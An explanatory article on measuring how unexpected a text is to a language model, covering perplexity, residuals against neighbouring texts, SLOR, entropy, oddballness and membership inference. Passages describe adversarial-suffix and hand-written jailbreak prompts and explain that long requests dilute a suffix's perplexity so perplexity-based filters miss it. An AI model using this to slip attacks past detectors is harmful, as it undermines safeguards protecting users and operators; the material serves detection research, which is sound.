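# Judging how unexpected a text is to a language model by comparing it with similar texts

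## What does it mean for a text to be unexpected to a language model?

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, giving a probability to every possible next word (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). These probabilities are mostly useful for generating text, but they can also be used to score an existing text by how much probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. The lower those probabilities are, the more unexpected the text is to the model. Engineers use such scores to look for odd text, such as a tampered log file or a string of characters built to confuse a chatbot. But some ordinary texts, such as patent claims and lists of rare surnames, also get low probabilities. One remedy is to judge a text by how far its probability differs from the probabilities the model gives to similar texts.

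### From tokens to a score

Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A separate procedure builds the vocabulary beforehand by repeatedly merging the character sequences that most often appear next to each other. According to *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of the same textbook, vocabularies have 50,000, 100,000 or even 200,000 tokens. At that size, most English words are one token each, and rarer words break into pieces. For example, the tokenizer used in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), a linguistics study, splits "individualism" into three tokens. Words in other languages break into more pieces. In the textbook's example, a 16-word recipe sentence in Spanish takes 33 tokens, while its 14-word English translation takes 18.

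The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(text) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

This sum is the log-probability of the text, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never above zero, and it falls as the text gets longer because each additional token adds the logarithm of a number below one, which is negative. To compare texts of different lengths, we divide the sum by the number of tokens. From here on, "log-probability" refers to this per-token mean unless stated otherwise.

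In a small example from Jurafsky and Martin, a language model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns the next word, "all", a probability of 0.44. It then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. Suppose it assigns "fish", the word after that, a probability of 0.50.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.821 |
| the | 0.77 | −0.261 |
| fish | 0.50 | −0.693 |
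| Sum | 0.169 (product) | −1.775 |
| Mean per token | | −0.592 |

If the sentence instead ends in "gravel", with an assumed probability of one in ten thousand, that token contributes −9.210 and the mean drops to −3.431. The change lowers the mean of the three-word ending by almost three nats, but it would lower the mean of a three-hundred-token text by only about 0.03.

Surprisal and perplexity are two common ways of expressing the same quantity. Surprisal is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so a higher value means less expected, and a token that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it. The "fish" ending has a perplexity of 1.81 and the "gravel" ending one of 30.9, roughly as if the model had been choosing among 31 equally likely tokens at each step. Much stranger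 text can have a far higher perplexity. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a forum post about prompts written to get round a chatbot's refusals, shows one such prompt with a perplexity of 3,185, which corresponds to a mean log-probability of about −8.1. One token in it has a log-probability of −11.68, or a probability of about 0.001%. Saying that a model is "surprised" by such text is shorthand for these numbers, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explicitly uses the term only in its information-theoretic sense.

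The score also depends on how one computes it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long document has to be scored in pieces. Hugging Face ran one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, over the same test text in two ways. Cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 19.44. Using overlapping blocks, which leave more context before most tokens, gave 16.44. The difference is about 0.17 nats per token. To compare texts, one therefore has to score them all with the same model, tokenizer and treatment of context.

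### Similar texts and foreign texts

The usual way to find similar texts is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. A text's nearest neighbours are the stored texts whose vectors lie closest to its own. In *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026), the vectors had 384 or 768 numbers, depending on the embedding model. The search engine compared them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. It recommended only documents that scored above 0.8.

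Which texts count as similar depends on how the embedding model was trained. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to place paraphrases close together, which may not place a question near its correct answer. A patent on a bicycle brake and a magazine column about bicycle brakes share a topic but may differ greatly in how predictable they are to a language model.

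Odd texts come in two sorts that are easily confused. One is the anomaly, a single item that is improbable given the process that produces the rest. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (Hyndman and Frazier, 2026), a statistics paper that does not deal with text, defines an anomaly as an observation with unusually low probability under a model. It scores each observation by the probability of a surprisal at least as large as the one observed, so flagging every score of 1% or lower falsely flags 1% of normal observations.

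Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source than the rest of the data. Spanish recipes in a stream of English court reports are OOD, even if each is an ordinary recipe. A court report with one forged paragraph is anomalous, even though it comes from the same source as the other reports. A single score often has to cover both cases, and it can be large for different reasons. In Hyndman and Frazier's example of a regression that predicts an outcome from its circumstances, the surprisal is large when the outcome is far from the prediction, but also when the circumstances are so atypical that the prediction is poor. Similarly, a text may have a large score because it is a strange patent among ordinary patents, or because it is so unlike any document on file that the estimate for it is useless.

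### Unexpected for a text of its kind

Hyndman and Frazier's best illustration is from cricket. A batter is "not out" if nobody has dismissed him by the end of an innings, and how often this happens depends a good deal on skill and era. They therefore modelled each player's number of not outs from his runs per innings and the year of his debut. Trent Boult of New Zealand had 46 not outs in 94 innings. Sixteen players with at least 20 innings had a higher share of not outs, so his raw figures do not stand out. But the model predicted 22.0 not outs for a player like him, and he ranked as the second most anomalous of 3,214 batters.

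The same distinction applies to text. A text's log-probability alone measures how improbable the text is to a language model. How improbable it is for a text of its kind depends on where that log-probability falls among those the same model gives to other texts of that kind. This comparison uses the original log-probabilities. They are not recomputed with a prompt stating that the text is, for example, a patent.

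The quantity that answers the second question is the residual:

residual = observed log-probability − expected log-probability

The expected log-probability is an estimate of what the model would give an ordinary text of the same kind, for example the average over the text's nearest neighbours. A negative residual means that the text is more surprising than texts of its kind, and a positive one that it is less surprising. Some kinds of text vary more than others, so it helps to divide the residual by the typical spread of log-probability among similar texts, which gives the standardised residual. Some invented figures:

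| Text | Observed | Expected | Spread | Residual | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent claim | −3.50 | −3.60 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.3 |
| News sentence | −3.00 | −2.20 | 0.25 | −0.80 | −3.2 |
| Opening of a software licence | −0.40 | −2.40 | 0.40 | +2.00 | +5.0 |

The patent claim has the lowest raw log-probability of these texts, but its residual is ordinary. The news sentence has the most unusual residual.

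Everything now hangs on which texts supply the expectation, that is, on the reference class. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), a linguistics study, used the narrowest one available. It restated the surprisal of each person or thing mentioned in a document as a number of standard deviations above or below that document's own mean, because length affects surprisal and documents of different genres differ in length. That works for comparing parts of a document with each other. It could not reveal that the whole document was strange, since the yardstick would be strange too. (Work of this kind starts from surprisal, so its signs run the other way: a positive value there is the surprising one.)

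### Two tails

Residuals far from zero are interesting in both directions, for quite different reasons.

A text is far below expectation when the model predicts it much worse than it predicts similar texts. This suggests an anomaly but doesn't establish the cause, which could be a garbled file, a forged passage or a badly chosen set of texts for comparison.

If a text is far more probable than expected, one explanation is that it was in the model's training data and the model partly memorised it, as may well be true of the software licence above. Deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data is called membership inference. Privacy researchers have worked on it for years because a model that reveals its training data may reveal someone's medical record. *Win-k* (Arkhmammadova et al., 2025) states the principle behind one such method, which is that models show lower loss (mean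 surprisal) on memorised training samples than on similar samples from outside the training data. *TRAP* (2026) describes two simpler methods that in effect test the upper tail of the residual. They compare a text's probability with a rough estimate of how hard the text should be to predict, and flag texts whose probability is too high for their difficulty.

Membership inference needs the correction for the same reason that anomaly detection does. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) observe that an item may score like a training item simply because its type is over-represented in the data. Their answer is to subtract an expected score:

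calibrated score = score under the model in question − average score under comparable models

This has the form of a residual, but Watson and colleagues average one item's scores over new models trained on similar data, while the residual defined above averages one model's scores over different texts. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) connect the two approaches in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*. They ask whether a model's loss on an image is surprisingly low for that particular image. Because training comparison models takes a lot of compute, they estimate the expectation from the scores that the one available model gives to neighbouring images.

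Much of the evidence on estimating an expected score comes from privacy research, and no published study appears to have tested retrieved neighbours as a source of expected log-probabilities for spotting anomalous text. Privacy researchers can check their guesses against a known answer, whereas deciding if a document is anomalous is usually a matter of judgement. Rita and colleagues placed each of 500 test images in the training data of half of their 64 models, so every guess could be marked right or wrong. Their results need some discounting, because they deliberately mislabelled the test images to increase memorisation, which makes the method look better than it would on ordinary data. An estimate that works well for images a model has memorised may also do worse on text that is merely strange.

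### How researchers score a detector

A residual can be used as a detector by picking a threshold and flagging everything beyond it. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal items that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random anomalous item gets a more anomalous score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose two anomalies score 5 and 2.5, three normal items score 1, 2 and 3, and higher scores are more anomalous. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

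The AUROC depends on which pairs of texts are compared. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, converted simulated workplace logs to text and scored each employee's day by its mean surprisal. The AUROC over all pairs was 66.3%, but 99.53% of those pairs compared one employee's day of misconduct with another employee's normal day. An analyst investigating one person wants to know which of that person's days are odd, and the AUROC for pairs of days from the same employee was 68.4%. It rose to 85.1% when Angdembay counted only the surprisal of the behaviour record and left out that of the profile fields, which describe the calendar, the organisation and the employee's simulated personality.

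Another weakness of AUROC is that it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. Most items in practice are normal, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 100 texts in a million are anomalous and a detector catches half of them, those 50 correct detections come with about 10,000 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a stated low false-positive rate; Rita and colleagues use 0.1%. Among the language-model papers, *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports both this measure and AUROC.

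Accuracy, the share of correct decisions at one threshold, can fail to show the difference at all. When Watson and colleagues applied their correction to loss scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.7% while the AUROC rose from 67.6% to 73.1%. On CIFAR-100, a related set with more categories, the corrected loss score did slightly worse even by AUROC, at 90.3% against 91.1% for the raw score. Subtracting an estimated expectation usually helped in their tests, but the estimate has errors, which can outweigh the benefit when the raw score already separates the groups well.

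## Why is the raw log-probability a poor measure of unexpectedness?

The raw log-probability is often misleading because it depends on a text's length, subject and style as well as on anything odd in it. Estimating an expected log-probability takes work and adds errors, so it is worth doing only if the raw value is misleading.

### Length

The total log-probability of a text falls with every token, so a long ordinary text can easily have a lower total than a short strange one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show that no threshold on the total can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Language models give even ungrammatical sentences a probability above zero, and since grammatical sentences can be of any length, infinitely many of them have a lower probability than any given ungrammatical sentence. Arora, Huang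 and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tried whole-sentence probability as a detector, found it highly sensitive to length, and used perplexity instead.

Averaging per token removes this problem, but as with "gravel" earlier, a short odd passage barely changes the mean of a long text. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) observed this effect with adversarial suffixes, strings of machine-generated gibberish that attackers add to a request so that a chatbot will not refuse it. Longer prompts had lower perplexity, and plotting perplexity against prompt length on logarithmic axes gave points along a straight line. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* reproduces their measurements with GPT-2 and attributes the line to averaging.

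The explanation is a model with four parameters, namely the length and the perplexity of the request and of the suffix. An average request has 14.5 tokens and a perplexity of 10. An average suffix has 28 tokens and a perplexity of 25,000. If the request doesn't affect how predictable the suffix is (a big assumption, as the post concedes), the mean log-probability of the prompt is the average of the two parts, weighted by their numbers of tokens:

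mean log-probability = (request tokens × −2.30 + suffix tokens × −10.13) / all tokens

Points sampled from this model fell almost exactly on the measured ones. With the suffix held at its average values, one can calculate what happens as the request gets longer:

| Tokens in the request | Mean log-probability of the prompt | Perplexity of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | −7.46 | 1,732 |
| 100 | −4.01 | 55 |
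| 200 | −3.26 | 26 |
| 1,000 | −2.52 | 12 |

In the same tests, most ordinary prompts from SQuAD, a public question-answering dataset, had perplexities between about 10 and 90, concentrated between 20 and 50. So an attack with a 200-token request looks ordinary, even though its last 28 tokens are no less unexpected. Similarly, in the real attacks, prompts with a suffix became hard to tell from those without one as their length approached 1,000 tokens.

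Other odd prompts don't have a low mean log-probability. Some of the test prompts had twenty exclamation marks in place of the suffix, and their perplexities were only about 10 to 20, lower than those of most SQuAD prompts. Repetition is easy to predict, and Arora and colleagues found that it raises the probability of a text considerably. Jailbreak prompts written by people, which try to persuade a chatbot in normal prose not to refuse, mostly had perplexities between 20 and 60, so no correction for length would expose them.

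### Subject matter

According to Hu and colleagues, a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence is grammatical. "He went to the store" and "Cordelia went to the store" are both grammatical, but the first should be more probable because Cordelia is a rare name. For the same reason, a model could give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" even if it has learned the grammar. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", which may be explained by how seldom people have reason to mention several moons.

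Under some simplifying assumptions, chiefly that errors are rare and about equally rare for all messages, the theory reduces to two approximations:

log p(grammatical sentence) ≈ log p(message)

log p(ungrammatical version) ≈ log p(message) + log ε + log A

ε is the small probability of making an error. A is a factor that accounts for the number of possible errors and the probability of the messages that neighbouring sentences express, and Hu and colleagues treat it as constant. If we subtract the first line from the second, the message's probability cancels and only the error's effect on the log-probability remains. Without the subtraction, differences in log-probability between messages can easily be larger than that effect.

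Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. In one test, they pooled the sentences from five English datasets and measured how well a score could separate the grammatical ones from the rest. The AUROC never exceeded 75% for GPT-2 or the far larger Llama-3-70B, even when they adjusted the scores for length or word frequency (as SLOR, a correction from linguistics, does). When they compared each sentence only with its matched partner, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time. Both figures measure how often a grammatical sentence outscores an ungrammatical one, but the sentences are paired differently. The gap is modest, and the figures cover slightly different sentences because one of the pooled datasets has no pairs.

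The correlations within pairs are better evidence that comparison helps. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and this correlation generally weakened as their embeddings grew farther apart. This suggests that texts with nearby embeddings share much of what makes them probable or improbable, which is encouraging for any method that bases its expectation on similar texts. But the sentences in a good pair differ by a single error, whereas a new document may differ from the closest stored text in nearly every word.

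A grammarian wants to remove the message's effect on the log-probability, but a fraud investigator may be looking for an unusual message. An invoice for forty pianos sent to a dentist's surgery, for example, can be perfectly grammatical. The investigator's comparison therefore has to cancel the effect of what is typical of invoices and keep the effect of the unlikely order.

### Style, topic and the parts of a record

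Arora and colleagues made this kind of distinction for text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. They divide the features of a text into semantic features, which bear on the category, and background features, which don't. Background shift is a change in the background features, as when a classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews. Words of praise stay much the same, but "book" replaces "movie". Semantic shift occurs when the text belongs to a category absent from the classifier's training data, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a system for booking flights. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly distinguishes semantic shift from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same.

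If the two sets of features are independent, as Arora and colleagues assume, the log-probability of a text is the sum of a background part and a semantic part. A language model's score therefore reacts to changes in either, while a classifier's confidence in its answer depends only on the semantic part. To test this, they trained GPT-2 further on each set of normal texts and used its perplexity as the score. They compared it with the confidence of RoBERTa, a model of similar size which they had trained to classify the same texts. Four of their 14 pairs of datasets give the picture:

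| Normal texts | Foreign texts | Main shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other Wikipedia categories | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews of different length (IMDB) | Background | 97.9% | 66.2% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |

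Perplexity was the better detector in 11 of the 12 pairs with background shift but the worse one in both pairs with semantic shift. When the subject changes but the text is still news, the ordinary variation among news items largely hides the change.

In two pairs of datasets, high perplexity was good evidence that texts came from a different source, but poor evidence of whether a classifier would be less accurate on them. Perplexity distinguished Yelp reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier trained on film reviews was right about 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, slightly more than the 93.8% it managed on film reviews. In the other pair, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity scored 94.6% and the classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points.

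The workplace logs that Angdembay used are already divided into profile and behaviour. The mean surprisal of an employee's day is the token-weighted average of the two parts' means, as with the request and the suffix above. A general language model has no such categories, so somebody has to decide what counts as background.

| Part scored | AUROC, all pairs of days | AUROC, days of the same employee |
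|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| Profile | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| Behaviour | 84.3% | 85.1% |

The profile fields alone were about as good as guessing. Averaging them with the behaviour added differences between people that had nothing to do with misconduct. Leaving them out of the score improved the ranking of days for 58 of the 70 simulated insiders.

Scoring only the behaviour did not make the score independent of the profile. Angdembay swapped in another employee's profile and left the behaviour unchanged. The surprisal of the behaviour tokens rose by 0.15 nats per token in the model trained on these logs, but hardly changed in the same model before that training. The trained model therefore predicts behaviour partly from the profile that precedes it. This may be desirable, since one would expect a network administrator to behave differently from a salesman. But it means that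 a score built only from behaviour is already partly a comparison with people of the same kind.

### Foreign images that score higher than familiar ones

Perplexity did better than guessing in all 14 of Arora and colleagues' text comparisons, so foreign texts at least tended to get lower probabilities than normal ones. With images, the order can reverse. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on one set of images and then used it to score another. Glow can compute the exact probability density of an image. Their measure is bits per dimension, the surprisal in bits divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means the image is more expected.

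| Glow trained on | New images from the same set | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles assigned much higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to new images of animals and vehicles. The gap was about 3,300 bits per image of 3,072 values. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few unusual images can't explain the gap. Stopping the training early would not have prevented it either. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other types of model. One was PixelCNN, which, like a language model, predicts each piece of an item from the pieces before it.

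The effect ran in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density. This suggests that house numbers are an easy kind of image, and two further measurements support that reading. House numbers score 2.057 under a model trained on house numbers, and handwritten digits score 1.262 under a model trained on digits. The CIFAR-10 model does 0.33 bits worse than this on house numbers, and the FashionMNIST model does 0.57 bits worse on digits. Both sets of images are therefore unexpected to these models when judged against what is normal for their kind.

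Nalisnick and colleagues do not make this subtraction. They attribute the gap to the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model, based on an analysis that covers only a restricted class of models. The subtraction also requires a second model trained on the foreign images, which someone guarding against unknown inputs wouldn't have.

### A perfect model would have the same problem

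Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that failures of this sort will not disappear as models improve, at least for continuous data such as measurements. A probability density is an amount of probability per unit of something, so it changes with the choice of unit. A change of coordinates raises the density where it squeezes points together and lowers it where it spreads them apart.

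Suppose that a factory cuts square tiles with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and that the density of the side length x is exactly 1.5√x. Large tiles are then more common than small ones. Now let the factory record areas instead. The area is x², which grows at the rate 2x as the side grows, so the density of the area is the density of the side divided by 2x:

| Tile | Density when recorded by side | Density when recorded by area |
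|---|---|---|
| Side 0.1 m | 0.47 | 2.37 |
| Side 0.9 m | 1.42 | 0.79 |

The large tile has three times the density of the small one when tiles are measured by side, but only a third of its density when they are measured by area. Both densities are correct, yet a detector that flags the lower density will flag the small tile in the first case and the large tile in the second. If the factory recorded x to the power of 1.5, every tile would have a density of 1 and the detector could not tell them apart. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can make the density uniform for practically any continuous distribution. They also show that, with two or more variables, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

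Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to confuse a detector, but they worry that the default coordinates come from camera settings and image processing that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. They think an anomaly detector should give the same answer in any coordinates, at least with unlimited data, and that a detector that fails to do so relies on an unstated assumption about which coordinates are right.

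The argument doesn't carry over directly to text, because tokens are discrete and relabelling discrete items doesn't change their probabilities. But how the text is divided up does matter, and Le Lan and Dinh mention tokenization and even the choice of language as arbitrary decisions of this sort. The mean log-probability per token is especially sensitive to tokenization. For example, a sentence with a total log-probability of −54 has a mean of −3.0 if the tokenizer splits it into 18 tokens and −1.6 if it splits it into 33.

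Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in dividing one density by another. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. In logarithms, dividing means subtracting the score that a comparison model gives the same item. A residual based on neighbours is less reliable because it subtracts the scores of different items, so the factor cancels only to the extent that it is about the same for an item and its neighbours. Ratios also have a drawback, because someone has to choose the second distribution, which amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like.

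### When raw scores are good enough

A raw score needs no stored texts or second model, and in some settings it needs little correction. Perplexity separates normal texts from odd ones well when the normal texts are much alike and the odd ones are very different, as it did with film reviews and Yelp reviews. It also detects gibberish at the end of a short prompt.

There is also some direct evidence that perplexity tracks how well the training data cover a text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to measure how far a statement lies from a model's training data, because most developers keep that data private. They checked the measure on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, by counting how often each statement's six-token sequences occur in that data. Statements with higher counts tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation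 of −0.69. Their main analysis concluded that a model's internal separation of true from false statements breaks down as the wording becomes less familiar, and they reached the same conclusion when they repeated it with the counts in place of perplexity.

The correlation is based on only about twelve data points, so the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to −0.9. Each point is an average over one version of a single dataset of true and false statements. Some versions contain typos or stray punctuation, one uses the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and others are translations into French and Spanish. The subject matter is therefore almost the same at every point. Hu and colleagues would expect raw probability to be informative here, because the texts being compared carry about the same message. The correlation doesn't show whether a patent with high perplexity is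 any further from the training data than a news report with low perplexity.

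## Which simple corrections estimate the expected log-probability without retrieval?

*TRAP* points out that ranking texts by their raw log-probability amounts to comparing the model with a reference that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that reference assigns −10.82 nats per token to any text, whether it is a patent or a nursery rhyme. Simple corrections replace this constant with an expected log-probability that varies from text to text. They need no stored texts, but what counts as ordinary differs between them, and a correction that adjusts for a text's difficulty may also remove the oddity one is looking for.

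### Word frequency

SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, bases its expectation on how common the words are. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, define it as:

SLOR = (log p(sentence) − sum of log p(word)) / number of words

Here p(word) is the word's overall frequency, regardless of context, so the expected log-probability is the mean log frequency of the words. Kann and colleagues give the example of "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". As with "Cordelia" earlier, the rarer name makes the sentence less probable but not less fluent, and SLOR compensates for the name's rarity.

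The expected log-probability is far too low in absolute terms because context makes most words easier to predict. Ordinary sentences therefore have a SLOR well above zero, and the score is mainly useful for comparing sentences.

Kann and colleagues tested SLOR on 2,955 texts that four automatic systems had shortened and people had rated for fluency. SLOR had a correlation of 0.454 with the ratings, compared with 0.403 for the mean log-probability and 0.325 for perplexity. Its advantage over the mean shrank (0.437 against 0.413) when they split words into pieces, as current models do, and they suggest that frequency matters less for pieces than for whole words. In the pooled grammaticality test by Hu and colleagues, SLOR and the mean log-probability both beat the other scores, which suggests that correcting for length accounted for much of their advantage.

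SLOR assumes that a word's rarity lowers the model's log-probability by as much as it lowers the word's unigram log-probability. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) found that SLOR overcorrects for both frequency and length. Larger models needed less correction for frequency because they predict rare words better from context, although every model still needed a good deal. A formula with adjustable strengths for the two corrections matched human judgments better than SLOR.

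The frequencies should also come from the model's training data, which are often secret. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), a linguistics study, took them from Wikipedia instead.

SLOR was not the best predictor of acceptability in Wang, Kelly and Reitter's (2019) *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, which used 744 sentences from essays by non-native speakers of English. Their best model predicted each word from the three before it. Its score, with a penalty for misspellings, had a correlation of 0.465 with human ratings. Subtracting word frequency raised this to 0.528, but then dividing by length, as SLOR does, lowered it to 0.469. Wang and colleagues suspect that the value of dividing by length depends on the kind of language, since the earlier study that favoured SLOR mainly used machine-translated sentences.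 Their formula may also have contributed, because it rescales the log-probability to run from 0 to 1 before subtracting and dividing, so the division may not have the effect it has in ordinary SLOR.

A more basic problem for anomaly detection is that SLOR discounts the surprisal of rare words, whether or not they belong in the document. If someone replaces a word with one ten times rarer, SLOR subtracts an extra 2.3 nats from the surprisal.

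### The model's own expectation

A language model also provides an expectation of its own. At each position, one can calculate the average surprisal if the next token really were drawn from the model's probabilities. This average is the entropy:

H = −sum over all tokens w of p(w) × log p(w)

The expected log-probability at that position is −H, so the residual is log p(token) + H. Its average is zero for text that follows the model's predictions, which gives zero a meaning it lacks in SLOR. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of log p(w) under the same probabilities, gives a standardised residual:

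z = (log p(token) + H) / σ

Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, describe a membership test, Min-K%++, that averages such scores over a text's least probable tokens. (Their formula subtracts a mean log-probability from a loss, so one of the two needs its sign reversed.)

The table scores the Tuvalu sentence both ways. All the figures are invented, and every word counts as one token.

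| Token | Log-probability | Log word frequency | Minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | −3.0 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| is | −1.8 | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| a | −1.9 | −3.9 | −3.6 |
| citizen | −6.5 | −10.5 | −6.0 |
| of | −0.5 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Tuvalu | −7.5 | −14.0 | −4.4 |
| Mean | −3.53 | −7.00 | −3.83 |

SLOR is −3.53 + 7.00 = 3.47. The entropy residual is −3.53 + 3.83 = +0.30, so the sentence is slightly more probable than the model's own predictions imply.

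If the sentence ends in "France" instead of "Tuvalu", with a log-probability of −3.0 and a log frequency of −8.8, the mean log-probability rises by 0.75, to −2.78. SLOR falls only slightly, from 3.47 to 3.35, because "France" is also more common. The entropy residual rises by 0.75, to +1.05, because the entropy depends only on the preceding words, which are the same. The entropy correction therefore adjusts for how many continuations were plausible at that point, not for how rare the word is. If σ is 2.2 at the last position, "Tuvalu" has a standardised residual of −1.4, which is unremarkable.

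Entropy can be an unreliable correction because it comes from the same predictions as the log-probability. It equals the expected surprisal only if those predictions are right, and on unfamiliar input they may be wrong. If the model is too confident, ordinary text of an unfamiliar kind will look anomalous. A model that can't follow the text will spread its probability over many tokens, so almost any continuation will look normal.

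The machine-generated suffixes described earlier, which averaged −10.13 nats per token, show how large the second error could be. If the first few tokens of gibberish left the model so unsure that its entropy rose to 9 nats, the residual for the rest would be only about −1.1, even though the raw log-probability is nearly 8 nats below that of the request. Log-probabilities of stored texts of the same kind would give a safer estimate, because they measure how well the model actually predicts such texts.

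### Oddballness

Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2025), in *Oddballness*, also compare a token with its alternatives, but they use probabilities instead of logarithms. They start from the game of bridge. Any particular deal of the cards has a probability of one in 5.36 × 10²⁸, yet no deal is strange, because every other deal is just as improbable. Their measure adds up the amounts by which more probable tokens exceed the token that actually came:

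oddballness = sum over all tokens w of max(0, p(w) − p(token))

If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, their oddballness is 0, 0.45 and 0.85. In "I was born in …, a small village", any village name is improbable but none is very odd. In "I was born in New … City", anything other than "York" is very odd.

Graliński and colleagues used oddballness to find grammatical errors without training a model for the task. They flagged every token above a threshold and scored the results by F0.5, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are errors) with recall (the share of errors flagged) and gives precision more weight. On English learners' essays, GPT-2 XL scored 40.5 with oddballness and 38.9 with plain probability. Combining two models raised these scores to 43.2 and 39.3. A system trained on marked errors scored 72.9, so oddballness can't replace a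 proper grammar checker.

With another model, Mistral 7B, oddballness beat probability by 1.5 to 5.4 points on all six datasets, which covered five languages. Its best threshold also varied less, which is perhaps more useful. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, while the best threshold for probability varied fifty-fold, from 0.00006 to 0.003. An oddballness threshold chosen on one kind of text is therefore more likely to work on another.

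Grammatical errors are a narrow kind of anomaly, and the texts were split into sentences, so these results don't show whether the measure can find a strange document. Oddballness also shares the weakness of entropy, since it is near zero for every token when the model spreads its probability evenly. And it hardly distinguishes unlikely tokens from nearly impossible ones. If one token has a probability of 99%, an alternative at 1% scores 0.98 and one at one in a billion scores 1.00.

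### Compressed size

An ordinary compression program can supply an expectation too. Zlib shortens a text mainly by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences, so the compressed size measures how much a text repeats itself. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) introduced the following score for finding memorised text:

zlib ratio = mean surprisal / compressed size in bits

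A low ratio means that the model gives the text a higher probability than would be expected from its compressed size. The experiment used the largest GPT-2 model to generate 200,000 texts in each of three ways, ranked them by several scores and checked 100 of the top 1,000 for each combination of generation method and score. The table shows how many of each 100 were memorised.

| Ranking score | Generated from nothing | Generated with more randomness at the start | Generated from a few words of web text |
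|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Zlib ratio | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Ratio to the smallest GPT-2's surprisal | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Comparison with a lowercased copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |

Perplexity did badly because many of its top candidates were repetitive, such as "I love you" over and over. GPT-2 assigns such text a high probability, but zlib also compresses it well, so ranking by the ratio removes it from the top of the list.

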